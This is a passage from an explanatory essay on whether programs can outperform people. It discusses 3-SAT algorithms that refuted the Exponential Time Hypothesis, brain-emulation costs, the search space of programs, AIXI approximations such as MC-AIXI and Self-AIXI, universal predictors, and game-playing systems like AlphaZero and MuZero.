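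The algorithms have no practical use. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates the size at which Anthropic's algorithm begins to beat the best earlier methods. For lists with as many conditions as variables, this threshold was originally about 2^33,858 conditions. Majdoddin's improvements reduce it to 2^420, which is still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the threshold is still around 2^8,600,000,000 variables. Majdoddin also proves that a broad class of similar algorithms can't beat the earlier methods below about 2^6,000 variables.

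Most of the theory still holds with small changes. Brunner and colleagues recommend replacing ETH with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, from 1990. It rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^0.99) steps for a list of conditions of length L, and the same is true with any other fixed exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. If the van's n addresses are points on a flat map and distances are straight lines, ETH implied that no algorithm could find the shortest route in a number of steps whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The older hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.49) steps.

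Some problems did become easier in theory. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of vertex cover. One version of this problem is to place as few guards as possible in a building so that every corridor has a guard at at least one end. If the guards' positions must also form a connected network, the saving may disappear, because the usual translation into 3-SAT uses about n log n variables and the extra factor of log n more than cancels it.

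*Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) describes a larger reversal for cluster editing, the problem of adding or removing as few links as possible to turn a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. Researchers had used ETH to show that the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of changes, k. That proof fails without ETH, and the new 3-SAT algorithms lead to a method whose exponent grows more slowly than k.

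Majdoddin points out that a related hypothesis by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams was also refuted. It concerns satisfying as many conditions as possible from a list whose length is proportional to the number of variables. The gain is again purely theoretical, since for lists with as many conditions as variables, even Majdoddin's improved method isn't faster than the best earlier ones below about 2^1,016 conditions.

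The new 3-SAT algorithms don't settle whether P equals NP, because they still take more than polynomial time. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes that they don't directly break existing encryption either. But they weaken any argument that treats the hardness hypotheses as established limits. Those hypotheses are also a poor guide to practical performance, since planning programs were already solving lists with millions of variables before ETH was refuted, and its refutation hasn't made them any faster.

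### What a brain-sized program would cost

A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at least one kind of machine with human-level abilities needs little power. A program that imitates a brain could need much more. Husfeldt roughly estimated the computing power needed to run Einstein's brain in the comments on *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (2015), a blog post by the mathematician Olle Häggström. He assumed that the number of operations grows with the square of the number of neurons and that the brain needs 100 updates a second. With a billion neurons, the simulation would take 100 billion ordinary computers.

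Another commenter replied that each neuron has only about 1,000 connections, so a program doesn't need to consider every pair of neurons. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. At one operation per connection and 100 updates a second, a program would need 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is 1% of the capacity of a supercomputer that can perform 10¹⁸.

Whether such a program could feasibly be run depends mainly on how much of the brain's detail it has to reproduce. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives the computing power needed per neuron for several kinds of model. The table applies these figures to a brain of 10¹¹ neurons.

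| Model of a neuron | Operations per second, per neuron | Whole brain | Brains the supercomputer could run in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ | 10,000 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 8 |
| Each neuron split into many parts | 1.2 to 12 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ to 1.2 × 10²¹ | None (120 to 1,200 times too slow) |

Nobody knows which level is sufficient. An emulation would also probably use more computation than is needed to produce the same abilities, just as simulating the neurons of someone doing long division takes far more computation than dividing the numbers directly.

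Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task to a quarter or less each year. If this continued, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about 250,000 dollars in six years and less than 1,000 dollars in ten.

Physics will stop the trend eventually. Genewein and colleagues list several limits that apply to any superintelligence:

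- Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts can pay for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.
- Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. The parts of a large computer therefore have to wait for one another.
- Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region of limited size and energy can hold.
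- Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to produce.
- Measurements have limited precision, so some events will remain unpredictable.

The physical limits on computation are far above what brains do, so they give no reason to expect a ceiling near the human level. If each of a brain's 10¹⁴ connections carries ten signals a second, Landauer's principle would allow about seven million bit erasures for the energy the brain uses per signal. Engineers may never get close to that limit, and digital hardware may always be less efficient than an analogue design.

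The last two limits matter more because a faster program doesn't remove them, just as it couldn't shorten the wait for experiments in a ten-year research project. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their list of limits can't be used to determine whether any particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

### The Library of Turing

Husfeldt imagines a library that contains every program. He thinks it would be complacent to suppose that evolution has already produced the best possible problem solver, but he doubts that anyone will find the book that describes a better one.

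Exhaustive search wouldn't find even his 23-character program that prints "Hello, world!". A computer checking a billion programs per second since the Big Bang would not yet have finished the 13-character programs.

Husfeldt concedes that exhaustive search isn't the only method. Evolution found the human brain through a long series of small improvements, so at least one path through the library leads to high intelligence. But he thinks people don't know how to recognise such a path or follow it efficiently. For many problems, nobody has found anything better than exhaustive search despite decades of research on algorithms, and he cites P ≠ NP and ETH as formal versions of this pessimism.

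Häggström answers that the library has structure. If it had none, programmers couldn't write useful software. They can build on working programs, test parts separately and predict what a change will do, so they don't search through random strings. He agrees that P probably differs from NP, but doesn't see why finding a superintelligent program would require solving NP-complete problems quickly. People could imitate evolution and also use their intelligence to make larger jumps than evolution can.

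How much structure helps a search depends on the feedback it provides. Suppose somebody has to guess a text of 23 characters from an alphabet of 128. If the only feedback is whether the whole text is right, there are about 3 × 10⁴⁸ possibilities to try. If the guesser learns after each guess which characters are right, 128 guesses are enough, because each guess can test a new symbol in every position at once.

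The disagreement is therefore about whether partly intelligent programs give useful clues about how to make better ones. In 2015 Husfeldt thought machine learning, which relies on such clues, was an unlikely route. A neural network's training program measures how wrong the network's answers are and calculates how a small change to each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect the error. It then changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This method has since produced programs that write software and prove theorems, so the clues are useful in at least part of the space of possible programs.

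That doesn't show how far the gradient leads, and Husfeldt could still be right that it ends before the program he has in mind. He admits that he is betting the future of civilisation on the difficulty of a problem he can't define. But his calculation applies only to blind search, and Genewein and colleagues note that blind search fails in nearly every realistic setting, including chess. They attribute progress mainly to methods that search more efficiently.

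### What evolution's success shows

Shulman and Bostrom examine two arguments that start from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. The first is that the problem can't be extremely difficult for engineers, since a blind process solved it. The second is that people could repeat the process by running artificial evolution on fast computers.

One estimate of the cost of repeating evolution starts by counting neurons. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, they would have 10²⁴ in total. Multiplying by ten to include other animals gives 10²⁵. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, and finishing within one year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how neurons are modelled. Even the lowest figure is ten trillion times the speed of a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second.

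Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural evolution went into traits such as immune systems, the same lethal mutations kept recurring, and selection often favoured brains that used less energy over more intelligent ones. Artificial evolution could test for intelligence directly, perhaps in very simple surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, but they have no good basis for choosing between these figures. A supercomputer could manage much of the range of estimates if the savings were 25 powers of ten, but none of it if they were five.

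Both arguments also assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Even if intelligent life arose on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, every civilisation would find that it had evolved on its own planet, because no civilisation would exist on the others. Given this observation selection effect, our existence may provide little evidence about how hard intelligence is to find.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom use an example in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails. Each person gets a room, the rooms are numbered from 1, and you find that yours is one of the first ten.

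- Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. Being in the first ten rooms was certain after heads but had a probability of only 1% after tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101.
- If you add the Self-Indication Assumption, you also favour hypotheses on which more people exist. Before you see the number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing it cancels the advantage exactly, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

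The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence is easy to evolve, since there would then be many more observers like us. It would outweigh almost any contrary evidence. But the same reasoning would make us certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, as long as we gave that hypothesis any initial probability above zero. Many people consider this a reason to reject the assumption.

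Without it, we have to look for evidence that selection effects can't explain. Our own ancestors must have evolved whatever intelligence requires, or we wouldn't be here to ask the question, but other animals didn't have to. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches.

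This suggests that animals with simple nervous systems can evolve into clever ones without much luck. The steps before and after that are still uncertain, because all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and only one lineage that we know of reached the human level. It may also be impossible to extend an octopus's way of thinking that far, much as a chess program can't be extended into a scientist. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, given this record, intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve. But the record rules out many of the ways that could be true, so it should make us somewhat more confident that people can build human-level AI.

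The selection effect affects only our estimate of how hard such a program is to find. However lucky evolution was, the brain it produced fits in a skull and runs on 20 watts. Engineers can also study that brain without repeating the search that led to it.

### A theorem against learning from data

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that no practical method can produce human-like AI by learning from human behaviour. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as her time allows, each pairing a situation with a suitable human response, and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She wants a program of limited size that responds suitably in new situations, and it need only beat random guessing by a meaningful margin.

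The theorem is that no method can do this efficiently for every possible source of examples, unless efficient randomised programs can solve every problem in NP. The proof works as follows:

1. Take a source of examples that is one of two kinds. Either some short program gives a correct answer every time, or no short program does noticeably better than chance.
2. Telling these two kinds apart is known to be intractable, under the assumption about NP.
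3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method that always succeeded when success was possible. Run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones.
4. If the program beats chance, the source is of the first kind. If it doesn't, the source is of the second. The method would thus solve the intractable problem, so it can't exist.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies an unjustified assumption in the intractability proof. The theorem covers methods that must work for any source of examples, including sources built to hide an answer. Human behaviour is one particular source, so proving that machine learning can't imitate it would require showing that it is one of the hard ones.

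Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like", which nobody has. It would also have to consider the built-in preferences of actual learning systems, since a method that fails on some sources may do well on the kind that people produce.

This objection seems decisive against the broad conclusion. The proof uses no facts about humans, so the same reasoning would apply to labelling photographs, which neural networks routinely learn to do from correctly labelled examples. The theorem does rule out a learning method that works efficiently on everything, but people don't have one either. It also concerns imitation, whereas a program that outperforms people could learn partly from experiments, games or proofs whose results it can check.

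### Programs that discover algorithms

People have already built programs that search for better programs. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, starts with working code and a way to score it. Language models generate changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Changes made by language models are much more likely to be sensible than random edits.

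AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method, based on a 1969 algorithm, needed 49. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important part of the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which reduced total training time by 1%. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

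DiscoRL, another Google DeepMind project from 2025, searched for learning rules. Human researchers normally write the rule that determines how an agent changes after receiving a reward. DiscoRL represented the rule as a neural network, let many agents learn with it, and adjusted it so that the agents would get more reward. A rule developed on 57 Atari games outperformed the best human-designed rules on those games and worked well on games it hadn't been developed on. This is close to the search that Husfeldt thought people didn't know how to conduct, because it searches for a method of learning.

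By late 2026, general-purpose models were finding algorithms that specialists had thought impossible. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 16 and the proof passed a computer check the next day. Three weeks earlier, few researchers would have looked for such an algorithm, because they assumed none existed. Majdoddin, who worked with Anthropic's Claude models, dated his improvements to Anthropic's version October 30, four days after OpenAI announced its result.

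These discoveries vary enormously in size. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is a small gain that Google uses every day, while the 3-SAT algorithms overturned a famous hypothesis but are useless on any list of conditions that would fit in the universe. But in each case, guided search found programs that blind search could never have reached.

All these searches had a quick and reliable test. A computer can count multiplications, measure running time, add up a game score or check a formal proof. It's much harder to test whether a program would outperform a whole research field over ten years, because a direct test would take a long time and people would have to judge many of the results. A search for such a program therefore has to use quicker substitute tests, and a program can score higher on these without becoming more capable in general.

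## How well have working programs approximated the ideal agent?

AIXItl is an explicit algorithm, but it would need billions of years to choose one action. To run on a real computer, a program has to give up much more of AIXI's generality. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) described the first version that a workstation could run. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW (MC-AIXI for short), has the same two parts as AIXI, a weighted mixture of hypotheses and a search through possible futures, but uses a version of each that needs far less computation.

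### Trees in place of programs

MC-AIXI turns its history into a string of bits. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the last few. For example, a tree might give the next bit a 30% chance of being 1 whenever the last two bits were a 1 and then a 0. The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If a particular pattern of recent bits has so far been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). As in Solomonoff's prior, each extra bit in a tree's description halves the tree's weight.

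There are 677 trees that look at most four bits back, and more than 10¹⁸¹ that look at most ten bits back. An older method called context-tree weighting can average over all of them exactly without listing them. For each context n, it combines two probabilities for the bits seen there:

$$P_n=\tfrac12 K_n+\tfrac12 P_{n0}P_{n1}$$

K is the probability estimated from counts in that context alone. The other term is the product of the combined probabilities of the two contexts that extend one bit further back. At the maximum depth, P equals K. A new bit changes only the contexts along one path through the tree, so the computation per bit grows with the depth rather than with the number of trees.

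Suppose the maximum depth is one and the agent has seen a 0 followed by eight more alternating bits. The tree that looks one bit back now has 70 times the weight of the tree that ignores the past, and the mixture gives the correct next bit a probability of 89%.

Gaining this speed means giving up a great deal of generality. Consider a sequence that repeats a hundred zeros and then a one. A very short program prints it, so Solomonoff's predictor soon learns it. But a tree with a depth of 96 bits uses only the previous 96 bits, which are all zeros at each of the last five positions in the cycle, so it gives the one a probability of about 1/5 at each of them. Veness and colleagues used depths between 32 and 96 bits in their experiments.

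### Sampled futures in place of exact planning

In tic-tac-toe, with nine actions and 19,683 possible observations, exact planning nine moves ahead would involve about 10⁴⁷ combinations. MC-AIXI samples some of them instead, using Monte Carlo tree search:

1. It picks an action, favouring those that have led to high rewards in earlier simulations and those it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a percept at random, with probabilities given by its mixture of trees, and repeats both steps from the new history.
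3. When it reaches a future it hasn't simulated before, it finishes with random actions up to a fixed horizon.
4. It adds the total reward to the averages for the actions it took, and starts again.

With enough simulations, the estimates approach the exact expectimax values for the agent's model. That says nothing about whether the model is right.

AIXI needs no special rule for exploration, but this depends on its planning far ahead. MC-AIXI planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few to include most of the benefits of new information. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random during training, at least 90% of the time at first and then gradually less.

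### What MC-AIXI could do

The agent received no rules for any of its tasks, only actions, observations and rewards as bits. The table gives its average reward per step and the resources it needed to perform at or near the best possible level.

| Task | Training steps | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
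| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In tic-tac-toe, a win earned 2 points, and the opponent moved at random. Winning takes at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 points per move. Kuhn poker is a simplified poker with three cards. Against an opponent who plays the game-theoretic optimum, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.06.

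The rock-paper-scissors opponent's only weakness was that it always played rock again after winning with rock. The best response is to play scissors, which loses to rock a third of the time, and to follow each of those losses with paper, which always wins. This strategy averages exactly 0.25, the score MC-AIXI reached.

In the tiger task, a pot of gold is behind one door and a tiger behind the other, and listening gives the tiger's correct position 85% of the time. In the extended version, the agent has to listen while sitting and then stand up before opening a door. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that compared only first actions, the average reward on the extended version fell from 3.97 to −0.97. On the other tasks the simpler planner did as well or nearly as well, probably because those tasks required little planning.

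The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent could detect only adjacent walls, food or ghosts in its direct line of sight, and a rough signal for nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

Across the eight smaller tasks, MC-AIXI matched or beat two other general learning programs. Veness and colleagues didn't compare it with people. They thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound, because its trees would need a prohibitive amount of experience. MC-AIXI shows that AIXI's design can lead to a working general learner, but it is far from superintelligent, since it needed five million steps for a three-card game.

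### A sampled intelligence test

Nobody can calculate a Legg-Hutter score exactly, but it's possible to estimate something similar by testing an agent on random programs. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, called their version the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generated environments in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random numbers. The estimated score is a plain average over N sampled programs:

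$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

Here p is a sampled program and V is the agent's reward in one trial. The formula needs no weights, because random generation already produces short programs more often. Almost 40% of the environments had programs of ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in one round. They also ran each environment a second time with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

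In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness had expected. The random agent scored lowest, and an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action scored second lowest. Next came three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much reward each action leads to in each situation. MC-AIXI scored highest. In shorter trials, it lost its lead because its model took longer to learn. More search consistently raised its score, while a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight, although the error bars were too wide to be sure.

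The choice of reference machine is the main weakness of such a test, since Leike and Hutter later proved that a machine can be chosen on which an agent that does nothing scores almost perfectly. Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on BF's tape from 2 to 20 and swapped the order of observations and rewards, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. But these are small changes to a single language, and they concede they tried no other. A language like Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists. They also suggest a machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge would be as common in the test as in life, but such a machine would be much harder to build.

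People didn't take this test, but they did take a related one that Legg and Veness describe. Its environments had three, six or nine states with randomly chosen connections, and people did no better than simple Q-learning. A program can therefore match people on average over artificial environments and still fail at almost everything people care about, so a high AIQ wouldn't show that a program outperforms people on human tasks.

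### Replacing planning with self-prediction

MC-AIXI took more than ten seconds over some choices because it ran a new search for each one. In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which doesn't search. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI predicts its own future behaviour using a weighted mixture of policies, giving more weight to those that have predicted its actions well. Like AIXI, it has a mixture of environments. For each available action, it estimates the reward from taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts it will, and it chooses the action with the highest estimate.

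The agent at the bottom of the playground slide sees no point in climbing if it expects to rest wherever it is. But if it reaches the top by accident, it slides down for the immediate reward. Once it has learned that it slides from the top, it counts the slide when it estimates the value of climbing, and it begins to climb on purpose. The agent thus builds good plans backwards, one step at a time, without any search. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that this resembles human planning, because people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

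Reaching the top by accident matters because an agent that never gets there never learns what it would do there. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI*, the original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on unjustified assumptions. The paper repairs the proof by making the agent take random actions at a small, fixed rate. Self-AIXI then eventually stays within a margin of the best achievable value, provided its own policy is among those it considers. The margin depends on how often the agent acts at random.

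AIQI, the same paper's agent without an environment model, predicts only the total reward that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The theorem gives sufficient settings for any chosen margin. If the margin is 0.1 and each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, it is enough for AIQI to add up rewards over 917 steps, distinguish 10,000 levels of total reward, and act at random once in 10,000 steps. The known way to ensure that AIQI's hypotheses include the truth about its own rewards uses a hypothetical reflective oracle.

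AIQI also lacks one of AIXI's strengths. Suppose it watches somebody repeatedly attempt a task in which a correct sequence of actions earns 1, any mistake earns 0, and declining to start earns 0.2. If the person finishes correctly only 10% of the time, starting looks worth 0.1, so AIQI learns to decline. AIXI could work out the rules from the same record and complete the sequence. The paper proves that AIQI can fail in this way no matter how long it watches.

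Genewein and colleagues conclude from these results that a predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. A general agent would then depend mainly on a very good general predictor, and neural networks have become the leading way to build such a predictor.

### Training networks on random programs

A neural network can learn Bayesian reasoning without anyone programming it to. Suppose half of its training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time. The best predictor gives heads a probability of 50% at first, 82% after one head and 89% after two. A network that minimises its average log loss over these sequences must make the same predictions. After training, its parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to each new coin using the flips it has already seen.

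In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues replaced the coins with random programs on universal Turing machines. A network that reached the lowest possible loss on data from all programs, weighted by the universal prior, would be Solomonoff's predictor. The experiments had to limit the programs' length and running time, but the results suggest that networks trained on such data can learn general prediction strategies. The theory describes what happens as those limits disappear. It also assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it, and neither is exactly true of real networks.

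Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much a small shortfall matters. Let w be the weight of an environment in the training mixture, and let η be the network's total excess log loss, in bits, compared with the ideal predictor. The total squared error S of the network's probabilities in that environment satisfies:

$$S\le 1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

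If the environment has a weight of one in a million, the ideal predictor's total error is at most about 14, no matter how long the sequence is. For a network with an excess loss of only 0.01 bits, the limit is about 11,000.

Li and Teng prove that the large second term is unavoidable in general. Suppose only one training sequence in a million has a particular opening, and the network guesses blindly for 10,000 steps after it. Each guess adds at most one bit to the loss, so the average loss rises by no more than 0.01 bits. But in an environment that always begins with this opening, the network makes 10,000 blind guesses in a row.

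When environments are weighted as they were in training, the average extra error is only of the same order as η. An approximation can therefore keep good average performance but lose the low regret that makes the ideal predictor so reliable. This may help explain why language models do well on broad benchmarks and still fail badly on unusual tasks. It is also a reason to add training data for rare but important tasks. In this example, raising a task's weight from one in a million to one in a thousand reduces η/w from 10,000 to 10 if the excess loss stays the same.

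These theorems compare a network with the ideal mixture but don't predict any particular network's excess loss. With a finite number of training examples, the expected excess loss can be infinite, because a network may give zero probability to something it has never seen. Genewein and colleagues note that measured performance often improves predictably with more parameters, data and computing power. This trend covers only the sizes people have tried, so it doesn't establish that training will reach the ideal.

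### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

The argument for this rests on the link between prediction and compression. A good code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a symbol the predictor gave probability p. A bit predicted with 90% confidence takes 0.15 bits if the prediction is right and 3.3 if it's wrong, so better predictions mean smaller files. Training a language model to minimise log loss on text therefore also trains it to compress text. Genewein and colleagues regard this training as a form of universal compression with limited resources, which improves with scale.

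The Hutter Prize, which Hutter founded in 2006, rewards the best compression of text from Wikipedia. The prize's premise is that compressing information is equivalent to intelligence, as *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) explains. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) reports that neural-network methods lead both the prize, which now uses a gigabyte of text, and a similar benchmark. The prize's top entry combines many networks that predict one bit at a time. These results are good evidence that neural networks can find patterns that older compressors miss, but a program that only compresses text doesn't choose actions or pursue goals.

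*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression doesn't show that a model weighs hypotheses by program length. A compressor may exploit only statistical regularities, such as common letters and repeated phrases. For example, a short program can print the first million digits of π, but an ordinary compressor treats them almost like random digits.

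This objection is right about what compression scores can establish. Goldblum and colleagues found more direct evidence when they measured GPT-3's preference for number sequences with short descriptions, but it covers only a small class of simple sequences. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that self-improvement depends on "symbolic model synthesis", the construction of explicit models such as programs. Current language models can write and run programs, including one that prints the digits of π, so this requirement is less of an obstacle than the title suggests.

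Strictly speaking, no language model is Solomonoff's predictor or shares its guarantees, because Putnam's argument applies to every computable predictor. A language model's training data also come from people rather than random programs, so its predictions reflect what people write about. The two are still loosely similar, since both use past data to favour some continuations over others, and both can adapt to a new pattern within a single sequence.

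The difference in training data may be an advantage for outperforming people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the practical answer to the arbitrary choice of universal machine may be to collect as much interesting data as possible and train an approximate universal predictor on it. The data then make relevant hypotheses more likely from the start, as a well-chosen programming language does for AIXI. A predictor trained this way would probably do worse than Solomonoff's on the output of random programs, but better on a medical question if neither were given further data first.

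### How much the theory contributed

Genewein and colleagues say that modern AI developments are arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory". They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which isn't a guide to building a modern engine. The success of current AI would be evidence for the theory if current AI were based on AIXI's design, but they don't claim that it is. Their judgment carries particular weight because Hutter and Legg are among them.

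Current practice also differs from the theory in how agents learn to act. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that developers usually treat a trained predictor only as a starting point for a policy, which they then adjust according to past rewards. Self-AIXI would instead keep using the predictor to forecast the consequences of its actions, including its own later behaviour.

Working programs also fall short of AIXI in continual learning. AIXI updates its beliefs after every percept and has no limit on what it can store. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent inside a world that can run any program is, by contrast, always limited by its own capacity, at least on the paper's measure of how well the agent keeps adapting. Genewein and colleagues list continual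 learning among the practical weaknesses of today's models, along with very long tasks and robust planning.

They think the theory gives some reason to believe that the present approach could reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive. They also expect that engineers may build a superintelligence before anyone unifies the theory with the practice of deep learning.

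## What do game-playing programs show?

MC-AIXI mastered only very simple games, but other learning programs now play chess, Go and Stratego far better than any person. Games provide unusually clear evidence about whether programs can outperform people, because the rules define the environment, the result is unambiguous, and a program can play the best humans directly.

The chess computer Deep Blue evaluated positions with rules that experts had worked out by hand. Its victory over the world champion was good evidence that a program can outperform people at chess, but weak evidence that a general method can find such programs. A program that learns several games in the same way is evidence for both claims.

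### How AlphaZero works

AlphaZero learns a game by playing against itself, starting with random moves. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but no human games or advice on strategy.

AlphaZero's neural network gives each possible move in a position a probability, which reflects how promising the move seems. It also estimates the position's value, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. AlphaZero uses this network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search like MC-AIXI's. The search also favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, and when it reaches a new position, it uses the network's value estimate instead of finishing the game with random moves. AlphaZero then plays one of the moves it simulated most often.

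After the game, it adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the final result more accurately. This training reduces the following quantity:

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. π is the share of simulations that each move received, and **p** is the network's probability for each move. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large.

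Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 400 of its 800 simulations on that move. Training then pushes the probability towards 50%. The next search starts from this better guess, so it can examine the move's consequences in more depth, which produces better training data. The process uses no human games, so human skill does not limit it.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI processors to generate games and 64 newer ones to train AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two. The fully trained version for each game then played a 100-game match against a leading program, with one minute per move.

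| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero also discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings by itself. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes it as the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. But only the learning method was general. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network can't play Go.

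### Learning the rules

AlphaZero needs a game's rules to simulate what would happen after each move. Nobody can write down such rules for most activities outside games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns its own model and plans with it.

MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns past observations into an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. The third estimates the value of an internal state and suggests promising actions. The search moves from one internal state to the next without running the real game.

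The training only requires these states to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and good moves, so they don't have to describe the board or screen completely. In a video game, for example, the states can leave out a flickering background that never affects the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, its median result was 2,041%. This required 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to learn from less data reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames, or about six weeks of play. The testers weren't the best players in the world, so MuZero's lead over human experts is smaller than these figures suggest.

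Applying a learning algorithm to a new kind of task usually requires an expert to adjust its settings, a form of human help that is less visible and harder to remove. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested DreamerV3, the third version of an algorithm called Dreamer, on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. The tasks included Atari games, simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and the video game Minecraft. DreamerV3 outperformed algorithms that specialists had designed for particular kinds of task.

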